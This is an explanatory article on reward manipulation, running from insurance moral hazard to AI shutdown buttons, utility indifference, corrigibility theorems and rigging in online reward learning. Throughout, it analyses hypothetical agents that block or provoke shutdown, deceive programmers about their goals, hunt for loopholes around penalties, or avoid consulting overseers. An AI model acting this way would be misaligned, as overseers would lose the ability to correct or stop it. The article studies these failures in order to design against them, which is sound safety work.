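# Reward manipulation by agents that can influence the events their rewards depend on

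## What is a reward that depends on an event?

Reward manipulation is a problem in incentive design. It occurs when an agent's reward depends on how an event turns out and the agent influences the event to collect more, although whoever set the reward wanted the event left alone. Most recent writing on the problem concerns artificial intelligence, but fire insurers faced it in the nineteenth century, and their version can be explained with arithmetic alone.

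Suppose a house is worth 200,000 and its owner has insurance that pays 300,000 if it burns down. The insurer doesn't intend to encourage a fire, but one would leave the owner 100,000 better off, and the owner is the person best placed to start it. Insurers call this moral hazard. *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (Baker, 1996) traces the term to an American fire insurance guide first published in 1862, the earliest use Baker could find. Economists later broadened the term to cover any way in which insurance weakens a person's incentive to prevent a loss. Over-insurance creates a stronger incentive, because the owner profits from the loss.

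The remedy predates the name. In the 1740s, the British Parliament acted against people who used marine insurance to bet on ships and cargoes in which they had no stake. An 1867 manual for Aetna agents, which Baker quotes, included the rule that "the insured should never make money by a loss". Modern contracts follow the same principle by capping the payment at the size of the loss. In an example from *Playing with Fire?* (Molk, 2018), the owner of a $100,000 house who holds $1 million of cover still receives only $100,000. With that cap, the owner of the first house has 200,000 with or without a fire, and so no longer has a financial reason to start one or, strictly, to prevent one.

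An incentive to burn down a house does not always lead to a fire, though. Molk argues that moral hazard depends on how strongly the owner responds to money, how much of the loss the payment covers, how well money replaces what burned, and how much control the owner has over the loss. He also tested the theory on more than four million American home insurance claims from 2002 to 2011. But fire losses were lower in the eighteen states whose laws let over-insured owners collect more than the house was worth. He suggests that owners respond to what they believe they would collect rather than to what the law provides, and that insurers in those states may have changed how they sell cover. The theory of reward manipulation leaves out these frictions by assuming that the agent knows the terms and maximises its reward.

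### The basic terms

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, use an example that can illustrate all the definitions. A concert venue sells alcohol, which only adults may drink. A robot hands out wristbands marked "18 and over" at the door and later serves drinks at the bar. Half of the people who arrive are adults, and the robot's impression of someone's age is right two times in three. It can give a wristband, refuse one, or ask for ID. Human staff recheck one person in a hundred and correct any mistake they find. The robot loses 1 point whenever it asks for ID and 1 point whenever staff catch a mistake. At the bar, it gains 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without.

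An *agent*, here the robot, is a system that chooses actions to maximise the reward it expects. A *history* is the sequence of the agent's observations and actions. For example, the robot sees someone who looks adult, gives them a wristband, sees the wristband still on at the bar, and serves them a drink. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action, given the history so far, such as "give a wristband to anyone who looks adult, then serve anyone who wears one".

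A *reward function* R assigns a number to each complete history, and the history just described earns 1. The *expected reward* of a policy π is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each history h is under the policy:

$$E[R \mid \pi] = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, R(h)$$

A policy that ends in −1 one time in 200 and in +1 otherwise has an expected reward of 0.99.

An *event* X is something that happens or does not happen in a history, such as "this person has a wristband". Its *indicator* I_X is the probability that the event happened, given everything the agent observed, so it is 1 if the event certainly happened and 0 if it certainly did not. The robot can see the wristband, so that event's indicator is always 1 or 0. If someone looked adult, received a wristband and kept it without any correction, the robot still does not know that person's age. The indicator of "this person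 is an adult" is then 200/299, or about 0.67. A fair coin toss that the agent never sees has an indicator of 1/2 in every history.

A *conditional reward* follows one reward function, R_1, if the event happens and another, R_0, if it does not:

$$R = I_X R_1 + (1 - I_X) R_0$$

In the bar example, X is the event "this person has a wristband", R_1 is +1 for serving a drink, and R_0 is −1 for serving the same drink. When the indicator is between 0 and 1, the formula gives an average of the two rewards, weighted by the indicator.

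The robot does either half of its job well when it has only the rewards for that half. With the rewards for the door, it gives wristbands to the people who look adult, and with the rewards for the bar, it serves exactly the people who wear wristbands. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that with both sets of rewards together, it gives everyone a wristband and then gives a drink to everyone who still has one. That policy has an expected reward of 0.99, against about 0.50 for judging people by their looks, because the occasional penalty at the door is small compared with the gain from another customer at the bar.

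### Riggable and unriggable events

The wristband scheme goes wrong because the robot controls who has a wristband. An event is *riggable* if its probability depends on the agent's policy, and *unriggable* if it does not. To put this exactly, write $I_X^{\pi}(h)$ for the probability of X when the history so far is h and the agent follows policy π from then on. The event is unriggable if, for every history h and every pair of policies π and π′,

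$$I_X^{\pi}(h) = I_X^{\pi'}(h)$$

Almost any agent in the same room as people can rig whether they press a button. The agent can guard the button, break it, distract the people, or act in ways that make them more or less inclined to press it. A coin toss in a distant city is unriggable because the chance of heads is 1/2 whatever the agent does.

An event can be unriggable even if the agent's estimate of its probability changes. Suppose someone at the door looks adult, and people who look adult are adults with probability 2/3. If the robot asks for ID, its estimate rises to 1 with probability 2/3 and falls to 0 with probability 1/3, so the average is still 2/3. The robot has learned the person's age without affecting it. The designers' error was to tie the drinks reward to the wristband, which is riggable, when they cared about age, which is not.

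Whether an event is riggable also depends on the agent, because the definition compares the policies available to a particular agent in a particular environment. Pressing a button behind a locked door may be an unriggable event for a machine that can neither reach the button nor talk to anyone, but it becomes riggable once the machine can send email. A designer who calls an event unriggable is therefore making a claim about the limits of the agent's abilities, which can become false if the agent gains new ones.

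*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) also uses the word *unriggable* for a process by which an agent learns its reward function. The process is unriggable if no policy changes the reward function that the agent should expect to learn from it. It is *uninfluenceable*, a stricter property, if facts about the environment already determine the reward function. For example, if a mother and a father agree on what the agent should do, asking either of them only reveals what they both want.

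### Intended influence, manipulation and false records

Agents are supposed to change some events. A thermostat, for example, would be useless if it didn't change the room's temperature. The difference between useful influence and manipulation is clearest in a device that is capable of both.

A heating controller might earn a reward for keeping the room near 20 degrees when somebody is at home, and a larger reward for saving fuel when nobody is. Warming a cold room changes an event that the designer built the controller to change. If the controller also runs the electronic lock on the front door, it could jam the lock so that the family cannot get in. This would change whether anyone is at home, which the designer meant only as a condition for choosing between the two rewards. The controller could instead feed a false "empty" signal into its own occupancy sensor while the family is at home,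 which would falsify the record of the event without changing the event itself.

The jammed lock is an example of "manipulating an event." People often confuse it with the false signal, but the two need different repairs. A better sensor would fix the false signal but not the jammed lock, because when the family is locked out, even a perfect sensor correctly reports an empty house.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats false records as a separate problem, in which the agent inappropriately influences the information that its reward function has about the world. The paper distinguishes this from tampering with the reward function itself, as when an agent rewrites the program that computes its reward. Manipulating an event can also be a way of tampering with the reward function. For example, if the event is a user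 correcting the reward function, an agent that prevents the correction does both. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of influence feedback tampering.

Warming the room and jamming the lock are harder to distinguish in mathematics than in English. By the definition that Everitt and colleagues use, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event (a reason to cause it as a means to reward) if the agent can cause the event and the event raises the reward the agent observes. A warm room and an empty house both meet these conditions. The difference is whether the designer wanted the agent to cause the event, but the formula for a conditional reward has no term for this and multiplies I_X by R_1 in both cases.

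### Why designers want such conditions

People usually want some control over an agent after they have started it, and a condition in the reward is a natural way to give them that control. This makes it difficult for a designer to do without conditional rewards, despite the trouble they cause.

Shutdown is the standard case. *Utility indifference*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes an agent with a goal such as making paperclips. The agent resists being switched off because it expects fewer paperclips if it is off, so it needs no separate drive to survive. Adding a shutdown routine to its code is not enough, because an agent that can rewrite its own code would delete the routine for the same reason. The designer therefore gives the agent its ordinary reward until somebody presses the shutdown button, and a reward for halting safely after that. This gives the agent a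 reason to keep the shutdown routine, but also a reason to interfere with the button. It gains by preventing the press if ordinary work is worth more to it than halting, and by causing the press if halting is worth more, either with a robotic arm or by giving its programmers a motive to press the button.

A change of goal has the same structure, with a second task in place of the halt. So do permissions, such as the wristband or a manager's approval that must come before an agent spends money. Feedback is the broadest case. Designers who cannot write down everything they want may instead let the reward depend on how people react, which can give the agent an incentive to influence those reactions. Arbital presents the button as a very simple case of the larger task of making an agent's goal depend on facts about people without giving the agent an incentive to manipulate those facts.

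### Where the problem was first posed for AI

The detonator scenario comes from *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). Someone sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it is turning against people. The threat does not stop the AI from misbehaving, because the AI can first take control of the explosives, the detonators or the person at the button, which is only a slight extra difficulty for a very capable system.

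Armstrong considered an AI that was indifferent to whether the explosives went off but otherwise had the same motives. He argued that if this AI decided to defect, it would most likely leave the explosives alone, because a plan with fewer steps has fewer ways to fail. The direct way to make the AI indifferent is to give destruction the same value as successful defection. But this requires knowing how much the AI values defection, and anyone who knew that could simply set the value to zero. Armstrong instead proposed adjusting the AI's utilities around one chance event connected to the explosives, using a formula that doesn't require understanding the AI's other goals.

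Seven years later Armstrong and O'Rourke sorted the methods that had grown out of this idea by their aims. The first aim is a reward that depends on an event without giving the agent any motive to manipulate the event's probability, which is what the concert venue needs. The second, which they call effective disbelief, is an agent that behaves as if an event could never happen, like a gambler who will bet against heads at any odds. The third is a seamless transition, in which the agent moves from one reward function to another and, until the change, acts as though it did not expect it. A shutdown button could fit any of these aims, depending on whether the designer wants the agent to be indifferent to the button being pressed, to act as if nobody will press it, or to make no preparations for it being pressed.

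## How much will an agent pay to change the event's probability?

Suppose an event has probability p, and an agent expects a reward of V_1 if it happens and V_0 if it doesn't. The agent's expected reward is

$$pV_1 + (1-p)V_0 = V_0 + p(V_1 - V_0)$$

If the agent raises the event's probability by d, its expected reward goes up by d(V_1 − V_0), where V_1 is its expected reward if the event happens and V_0 is its expected reward if it doesn't. This product is the manipulation incentive, and the agent will give up any smaller amount of reward to change the probability by d. When V_1 is below V_0, the agent gains by lowering the probability, so d is negative and the product is still positive.

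A fire would leave the owner of the over-insured house 100,000 better off. An owner who could raise the chance of a fire by one percentage point would gain 1,000 on average and, if they cared only about money, would pay anything less than 1,000 to do it.

The agent's incentive doesn't depend on the starting probability or the overall size of the rewards. Moving the probability from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as moving it from 0.8 to 0.9, and an agent that expects 1,000 one way and 1,001 the other has the same incentive as an agent that expects 0 and 1. Even a gap that small is enough to motivate manipulation if the agent loses almost no reward by changing the probability. A designer can narrow the gap with a compensating reward, tie the reward to an event whose probability the agent can't change, or make the agent lose more reward by changing the probability, usually through a penalty.

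### Setting the reward for shutting down

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies this reasoning to the shutdown button. In its model, the agent takes a first action, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent sees which they did and takes a second action. If they don't press it, the agent gets the ordinary reward for its task. If they do, it gets a fixed reward s for shutting down and a smaller one for carrying on, so it shuts down. The designer has to choose the value of s.

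Let V be the task reward the agent gets if it behaves normally and nobody presses, and let q be the chance that nobody presses. The agent could also take a preventive action, such as deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. This raises the chance of no press to q + d, but the effort lowers the task reward to V − c. The two options have these expected rewards:

$$\text{normal: } qV + (1-q)s \qquad \text{prevent: } (q+d)(V-c) + (1-q-d)s$$

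Subtracting the first from the second gives the agent's net gain from preventing the press:

$$d(V - s) - (q+d)c$$

The first term is the manipulation incentive, and the second is the expected cost. The agent bears the cost only if nobody presses, because the shutdown reward is the same whatever it did earlier. The net gain is positive whenever

$$s < V - \frac{(q+d)c}{d}$$

This proves Theorem 1 of Soares and colleagues: for any such preventive action, there is a level of s below which the agent prefers that action to behaving normally.

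Theorem 2 covers the opposite mistake. A provoking action lowers the chance of no press to q − d, again at a cost of c to the task reward. The same subtraction gives a net gain of d(s − V) − (q − d)c, which is positive whenever

$$s > V + \frac{(q-d)c}{d}$$

So if s is too high, the agent accepts a loss to get itself shut down. Soares and colleagues consider this potentially very dangerous. An agent that cannot reach the button could deliberately cause harm to make the programmers press it.

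For example, an agent's normal work might be worth 10 if nobody presses, with manipulation of either kind lowering that to 9. If someone presses, the agent receives s instead. The chance that nobody presses is 0.5 by default, 0.9 if the agent tries to prevent a press and 0.1 if it tries to provoke one. Prevention has a higher expected reward than normal behaviour if s is below 10 − 0.9/0.4 = 7.75, and provocation does if s is above 10 + 0.1/0.4 = 10.25. With s at 7, normal behaviour earns 8.5 on average and prevention earns 8.8. With s at 11, normal behaviour earns 10.5 and provocation earns 10.8.

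The safe band between 7.75 and 10.25 is lopsided because of who ends up paying. An agent that prevents the press will probably go on working and bear the cost, whereas an agent that provokes one will probably shut down and escape it. With other costs and the same probabilities, the band runs from 10 − 2.25c to 10 + 0.25c:

| Cost of manipulation, c | Agent prevents the press if s is below | Agent provokes the press if s is above |
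|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 7.75 | 10.25 |
| 0.1 | 9.775 | 10.025 |
| 0.01 | 9.9775 | 10.0025 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

As manipulation gets easier, the band narrows around 10, the value of normal work. A rough guess at the shutdown reward s is enough if the designer makes manipulation difficult, but s must be almost exactly right if the agent can manipulate people with a single well-chosen sentence. The correct value of s can also change. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that starts out indifferent may later win the lottery, which makes its normal work worth more than before and a fixed shutdown reward too low.

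Manipulation can even benefit the agent apart from its effect on the event's probability. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers an agent whose shutdown reward equals what it would expect to earn otherwise. If avoiding the button slightly lowers its expected reward, this agent lets people shut it down. But it might find another use for the button's hardware or computing power, and then it avoids the button to get that small benefit. In the numerical example, if preventing and provoking the event each brought a benefit of 0.1, the agent would gain by preventing it for any s below 10.225 and by provoking it for any s above 9.975, so no value of s would keep the agent from doing one or the other.

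Designers can try to discourage manipulation by making it use up resources. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates an agent that makes cars and can also press its own button or disable it. The agent has less reason to take either action if doing so means making fewer cars. The paper recommends designing the agent and the button so that disabling the button uses up as many physical resources as possible, because for most agents, silently disabling it would be more dangerous than pressing it.

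The two theorems cover more than manipulation. Soares and colleagues note that an agent might put extra effort into making sure that a machine it builds will obey shutdown commands. The programmers would want this, even though it takes some effort away from the task. But if it reassures them, it also lowers the chance that the shutdown button is pressed, and so meets the formal description of a preventive action.

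### Does the result depend on expected reward?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved a more general theorem that does not require the agent to have a numerical reward. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates it with its six assumptions. Five of them are familiar from decision theory:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
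- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the option it likes better.
- It does not care about shifts of probability between options it likes equally.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards from them.

The remaining assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result. Given all six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without it, and reliably cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with it. Because the agent gives no weight to the tampering itself, the theorem corresponds to the last row of the table, where any preference is enough.

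Thorstad rejects this assumption for agents that care about what people want. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. An artificial agent might similarly stop when asked, because the request is evidence that continuing could end badly, which lowers the value the agent puts on staying switched on. The agent may also dislike disobeying, which gives it a reason not to prevent shutdown. According to Thorstad, Thornley answers that it would be hard to train an agent to be averse to tampering with the button. Thorstad replies that designers would need to train that specific aversion only if the agent were otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and resist requests to stop, and the theorem doesn't establish that.

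His argument works best for an agent that someone has already asked to stop. An agent that disables the button in advance, or keeps people from noticing a fault, may never receive a request that it could disobey. To refrain from doing these things, it would have to care about requests that nobody has made yet, and assuming this is stronger than assuming that it obeys the requests it receives.

### The wristband robot in full

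At the concert venue, the incentive to change the event's probability is far larger than the reward lost by doing so. As before, half of the customers are adults, two in three look their true age, and staff recheck one in a hundred. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's full model, asking for ID always reveals whether a customer is an adult, so the robot risks a penalty only if it did not ask. To keep the same three actions at both steps, the model also includes "ask for ID" at the bar, where it only serves a drink with probability 1/2.

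Written with indicators, the rewards for the door and the bar are:

$$R_{door} = -I_{penalty} - I_{ID} \qquad R_{bar} = I_{drink}(2I_{wristband} - 1)$$

With the door reward alone, the robot gives wristbands to people who look adult and refuses people who look underage. One in three people who look adult are underage, and staff catch one mistake in a hundred, so giving a wristband to someone who looks adult reduces expected reward by 1/300. Refusing reduces it by 2/300, because two in three of these people are adults, and asking for ID reduces it by 1. For people who look underage, the reductions for giving and refusing are swapped, so refusing is best.

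When the robot collects both rewards, going by appearances loses 1/300 in penalties. It also earns a drink reward from the half of customers who end up with wristbands, for a total of

$$-\frac{1}{300} + \frac{1}{2} = \frac{149}{300}$$

If the robot gives everyone a wristband, it makes a mistake with half of them, and staff catch 1/200 of all customers this way. The robot loses 1 on each of those and gains 1 on everyone else:

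$$\frac{1}{200}(-1) + \frac{199}{200}(1) = \frac{99}{100}$$

The formula d(V_1 − V_0) explains why the difference is so large. If the robot refuses someone who looks underage, they still get a wristband one time in 300, because staff discover they are an adult. Giving them a wristband raises that chance to 298/300. A wristband is worth one drink reward to the robot, so the manipulation incentive is 297/300, while the extra risk of a penalty lowers its expected reward by only 1/300.

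### Raising the penalty

Armstrong and O'Rourke set the penalty for a mistake at 1, but their model is simple enough to solve for any penalty k. These are the robot's expected rewards for the three actions when a customer looks underage:

| Action at the door | Expected reward | k = 1 | k = 249 | k = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | (149 − k)/150 | 0.99 | −0.67 | −1.01 |
| Refuse | (1 − k)/300 | 0 | −0.83 | −1.00 |
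| Ask for ID | −2/3 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

The robot keeps giving wristbands to people who look underage until the penalty exceeds 249. The threshold is so high because two in three of these people are underage and staff check only one in a hundred, so a penalty of 249 reduces the robot's reward by only 1.66 on average.

When the penalty exceeds 249, the robot does stop, but it never goes back to simply refusing people who look underage, which is what the designers intended. It asks them for ID instead, because staff also penalise mistaken refusals and one in three of these people is an adult, so a large penalty makes refusing risky too. Above 399, the robot asks everybody for ID, which makes the wristbands always correct but bothers every customer at the door.

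More frequent checks work better. If staff rechecked more than three-quarters of customers, the original penalty of 1 would be enough to make the robot give wristbands to exactly the people who look adult, but staff would then be doing most of the robot's job.

### The case against penalties

The robot has only three actions, and the staff correct every mistake in the work they check, so it cannot look for a way around the penalty. A more capable agent could look for one, which is why Soares and colleagues think penalties are generally unsatisfactory.

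Suppose an agent has a different goal from the one its programmers intended. The programmers might correct it if they found out, so the agent gains by making them believe that its goal is the intended one. If they add penalties for deception, for blocking its shutdown button and for building new agents without buttons, the agent still wants them to hold the false belief. The penalty for deception just gives it a reason to search for some exotic way of influencing them that their definition of deception doesn't cover.

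Soares and colleagues think the search is a bad sign even if it is likely to fail, because it means the designers have built a system that looks for ways to harm them. They compare adding penalties to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns the bread, so that it competes with the heating coil. In their view, a good design would give the agent no reason to search.

A large enough expected penalty deters the kinds of manipulation it covers. If a manipulation would gain the agent d(V_1 − V_0), and the agent would incur a penalty k with probability r, then it stays honest whenever rk is larger than the gain. But for a kind of manipulation that the designer did not think of, r is zero, so no value of k is large enough. The penalty also leaves the gap between V_1 and V_0 unchanged, so the agent still has a reason to look for a manipulation that the penalty doesn't cover.

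Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, works out how large "large enough" is. His agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms, which reward it for deferring to a human, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The task reward never goes above B or below −B. In a one-step game, the agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve the action or switch it off. Waiting scores +1 on deference and the other two choices score −1, so an agent that does not wait gives up twice the weight on deference. One of Nayebi's conditions makes this loss larger than anything the agent could gain on truth, reversibility and the task combined:

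$$2\alpha_1 > 2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5$$

Here α_1, α_3, α_4 and α_5 are the weights on deference, truth, reversibility and the task. Nayebi proves that, under this condition and two similar ones for the lower weights, the best policy always waits, keeps the switch working and tells the truth.

A second theorem covers an agent that has learned the terms imperfectly. The chance that it acts without waiting, switches itself off, lies or causes an avoidable side effect is at most a constant times the size of the error, and the constant shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. But the error here is the largest over all possible histories, including any strange history that a search for loopholes might find. Soares and colleagues' worry therefore becomes a question of whether the training data covered such histories. Nayebi accepts this and describes what remains as the ordinary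 machine-learning problem of data coverage and generalisation.

The bound B on the task reward is essential too. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study an agent that gets a bonus γ for following a person's instruction to shut down or stay on. The bonus works if it exceeds the most the agent could gain on its task by disobeying. If the agent can gain at most 10 per task, a bonus of 11 is enough for one task, but three tasks require a bonus above 30. If the number of tasks is unlimited, no finite bonus is always enough. An infinite bonus makes the agent useless, because infinity plus a good result equals infinity plus a bad one, so the agent can't tell which way of doing its task is better.

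They propose a strict order of priority instead. The agent first compares its options on whether they follow the instruction, and uses task reward only to break ties. This keeps the agent useful while making obedience outweigh any number of tasks. It works well if the agent can be certain of complying, but when compliance is uncertain, the agent will give up any amount of task reward for the slightest improvement in the odds. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot with an absolute rule against killing, which might refuse to fetch coffee by car because any drive could end in a fatal accident. They think shutdown is easier to handle because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences. Soares and colleagues are less confident, and warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that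 it could still shut down.

### When manipulation means keeping up a pretence

Some manipulation requires an agent to keep up a pretence for a long time, not just make a one-off effort. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) shows that this limits the gain. The paper considers a regulator who pays people to make greener choices, such as cycling instead of driving, and pays more to people who need more persuading. Someone who already likes cycling could collect a larger payment by posing as a committed driver. But the regulator learns people's preferences from their past choices, so the impostor has to keep driving and gives up rides they would have enjoyed.

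They split the advantage of posing into a gain, which comes from shifting the odds towards larger payments, minus a cost, which comes from acting against one's own tastes. They prove that

$$\text{gain} \le R \times \delta$$

where R is the difference in value to the impostor between the largest and smallest payment, and δ is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far the impostor has shifted the odds over all the possible payments. With only two possible payments, δ is just the change in probability, and the bound equals d(V_1 − V_0). The result therefore extends the basic formula to any number of outcomes.

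They also show how long the pretence is certain not to pay. Let C be the smallest cost of posing in a single round, and let D measure how easily one round of choices tells a real cyclist from a real driver. Posing doesn't pay in any round t for which

$$t < 1 + \frac{2}{D}\left(\frac{C}{R}\right)^2$$

If C is half of R and D is 0.01, for example, posing cannot be profitable in the first 50 rounds. This guarantee lapses after that, and posing may or may not be profitable. The guarantee lasts longer when the two kinds of people are harder to tell apart, because each round of posing then gives the regulator less evidence and so does less to mislead them.

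Araldo and colleagues tested this in simulations based on real travel choices in London, in which the regulator offered 90p to people classed as drivers and nothing to those classed as cyclists. Posing as a driver left people worse off when the regulator learned from their behaviour, but better off when it believed what they claimed to be.

The inequality with δ follows from arithmetic, so it holds however the agent changes the event's probability. The guarantee about rounds is narrower because it assumes a person who picks one false identity and acts it out in every round without planning ahead, which Araldo and colleagues defend as realistic. It does not cover an agent that poses as a driver only in the rounds that most affect its classification and cycles in the others.

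## What happens when the event decides which goal the agent has?

The designers of the wristband robot wrote both drinks rewards in advance, and the wristband only decided which one applied. But often nobody can write the right reward in advance. Designers then start with a rough version, watch what the agent does, and correct the reward when the agent finds an unintended way to score well. If the agent is already working for reward when the corrections arrive, each correction is an event that selects its reward function, and the agent may be able to influence that event like any other.

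In online reward learning, an agent learns its reward function while acting on it, rather than learning it first and optimising it afterwards. This approach is still being proposed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists it as a possible remedy for badly specified rewards, because the designer doesn't have to get the reward right before the agent starts.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child would get a reward of 10 under the banker reward function R_B and 1 under the doctor reward function R_D. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". Asking the mother instead of the father raises the probability of the banker goal from 0 to 1, so the manipulation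 incentive d(V_1 − V_0) is 9, and the child asks the mother. Because it already knew both answers, it learns nothing from her and has picked its own goal by picking whom to ask.

An agent that can talk to people has many more ways to do this. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, suggests that it could ask certain people certain questions, wait until they are tired, or use leading questions. It could also exploit people's different reactions to similar cases. Many who would pull a lever to divert a train onto one person would not push that person in front of it, so an agent could ask about whichever case gets the answer it prefers.

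### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

A learning process, written ρ, gives the probability of each reward function R after each complete history h. After the history "asked the mother, heard banker", for example, R_B has probability 1. The agent's reward for a history is then the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by those probabilities:

$$R^{\rho}(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h)$$

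With two candidates, this is the conditional reward from the concert venue, and the probability of R_1 takes the place of the indicator.

The agent also has beliefs about its environment μ. For the child, an environment specifies what each parent would say if asked, so there are four possible environments. The child's prior ξ gives each environment a probability before the child asks anything.

In formal terms, a process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule η assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. For every complete history h and every R,

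$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

It is *unriggable* if, for every history so far, h_m, the expected reward function is the same under every policy π:

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent that updates its beliefs correctly cannot expect to shift them in a chosen direction. The converse fails. The same child, following the same rule of obeying whichever parent it asks, can fall into any of three categories depending on its prior:

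| What the child believes about its parents | Expected goal if it asks the mother | Expected goal if it asks the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | (R_B + R_D)/2 | (R_B + R_D)/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Their answers are independent, and either career is equally likely from each | (R_B + R_D)/2 | (R_B + R_D)/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
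| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

If the parents' answers are independent, the expected goal is the same whichever parent the child asks, but no rule η can reproduce the process. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks its mother becomes certain of R_B, and a child who asks its father becomes certain of R_D. The child's choice of parent therefore determines its goal in that environment, and η would have to assign R_B to the environment to match the first child and R_D to match the second.

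In all three cases the child starts with a prior and updates it on evidence, as in ordinary learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a companion post to the paper, warns that a process that fits this description can still be manipulated. The designer also has to specify how facts about the world, such as a parent's answer, affect what the agent should want.

### An agent that would rather not ask

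An agent can also manipulate its goal by not asking what the goal should be. Armstrong's 2015 paper contains a thought experiment, borrowed from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch, about an agent that doesn't know whether it should value cakes or deaths and considers the two equally likely. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which they want before it acts.

The agent won't ask if a simple design mistake makes it judge its future actions by its present, evenly divided values. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, which is less than the 1.5 it gets by causing three deaths without asking.

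The fix is to judge each future by the values the agent would have in that future. The single cake then counts as 1 and the three deaths as 3, so asking is worth 2 on average and the agent asks. But the fix fails if the agent has already worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth 1, while staying quiet keeps the agent's values evenly divided and makes three deaths worth 1.5, so the agent avoids hearing an answer it already knows. If the agent could instead produce three cakes or one death, asking would be worth 3 and staying quiet 1.5, so it would give up anything less than 1.5 to have someone confirm that cakes are good.

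Armstrong based his remedy on the theory of evidence. A rational person who knows that tomorrow's newspaper will convince them of something should believe it today. In the same way, an agent that knows it will be told to value cakes should value them already, so it gains nothing from silence. Armstrong called this principle "conservation of expected ethics". Under it, no action may change the probability that the agent expects to assign to any candidate set of values. The unriggable condition is the same requirement stated for reward functions.

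### Why unriggable is not enough

Armstrong also found a case that his rule did not cover. Suppose the agent can produce either three of one thing or one of another, where the two things are cakes and deaths, but it doesn't yet know which is harder to produce. It will find out before it acts, and with evenly divided values it expects to get 1.5. If it asks which value is right, a reliable source will name whichever is harder to satisfy. The agent would then produce one of that thing and get 1, so it avoids asking. But cakes and deaths are equally likely to be harder, so the probability that cakes are the right value is 1/2 whether or not it asks.

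The chess example in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* has the same structure. A fair coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent's goal is to win with the colour it gets. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that after heads it plays white with the goal of a black win, and after tails it plays black with the goal of a white win. The probability that its goal is a white win is 1/2 with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent still swaps the goals, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

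If the agent would win half its games by trying, and can always lose on purpose, swapping raises its expected reward from 1/2 to 1. The swap matches each goal with the colour that makes it easy, without changing the odds of each goal. The formula d(V_1 − V_0) gives zero for this incentive, because d is zero. It is wrong here because it treats V_1 and V_0 as fixed, and the swap changes both.

A milder case is a household robot that expects its owner home in an hour and thinks the owner is equally likely to choose cooking or tidying as its goal. If the robot can set its own goal by tossing a coin now, each goal still has a probability of 1/2, and the robot can start work an hour earlier. But half the time, it will spend that hour and the rest of the day on the job its owner would not have chosen.

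Armstrong's answer in 2015 was a stricter rule, under which no action may change the expected probability of any set of values given any fact h:

$$E\big[P(C(u) \mid h, a)\big] = P(C(u) \mid h)$$

Here C(u) means that u is the correct set of values, and a is the agent's action. The chess agent violates the rule because, given that the coin lands heads, the probability that its goal is a white win is 1 if it does nothing and 0 if it swaps. Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that satisfied the rule, and thought the rule might be too strong to be useful.

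The 2020 paper offers a surprising result about the gap between the two properties. By its Theorem 4, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, provided that the designer may enlarge the set of possible environments. The child with independent parents shows how this works, and in its case the original four environments are enough:

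| What the parents would say | Goal assigned to the environment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both banker | (3/2)R_B − (1/2)R_D | 14.5 |
| One banker, one doctor | (1/2)R_B + (1/2)R_D | 5.5 |
| Both doctor | (3/2)R_D − (1/2)R_B | −3.5 |

A child who hears "banker" from either parent knows that the other parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". The child's expected reward is therefore the average of 14.5 and 5.5, which is 10, the same reward that R_B gives. If the child hears "doctor" instead, the expected reward is the average of −3.5 and 5.5, which is 1. The environment now determines the goal, and the child cannot influence it.

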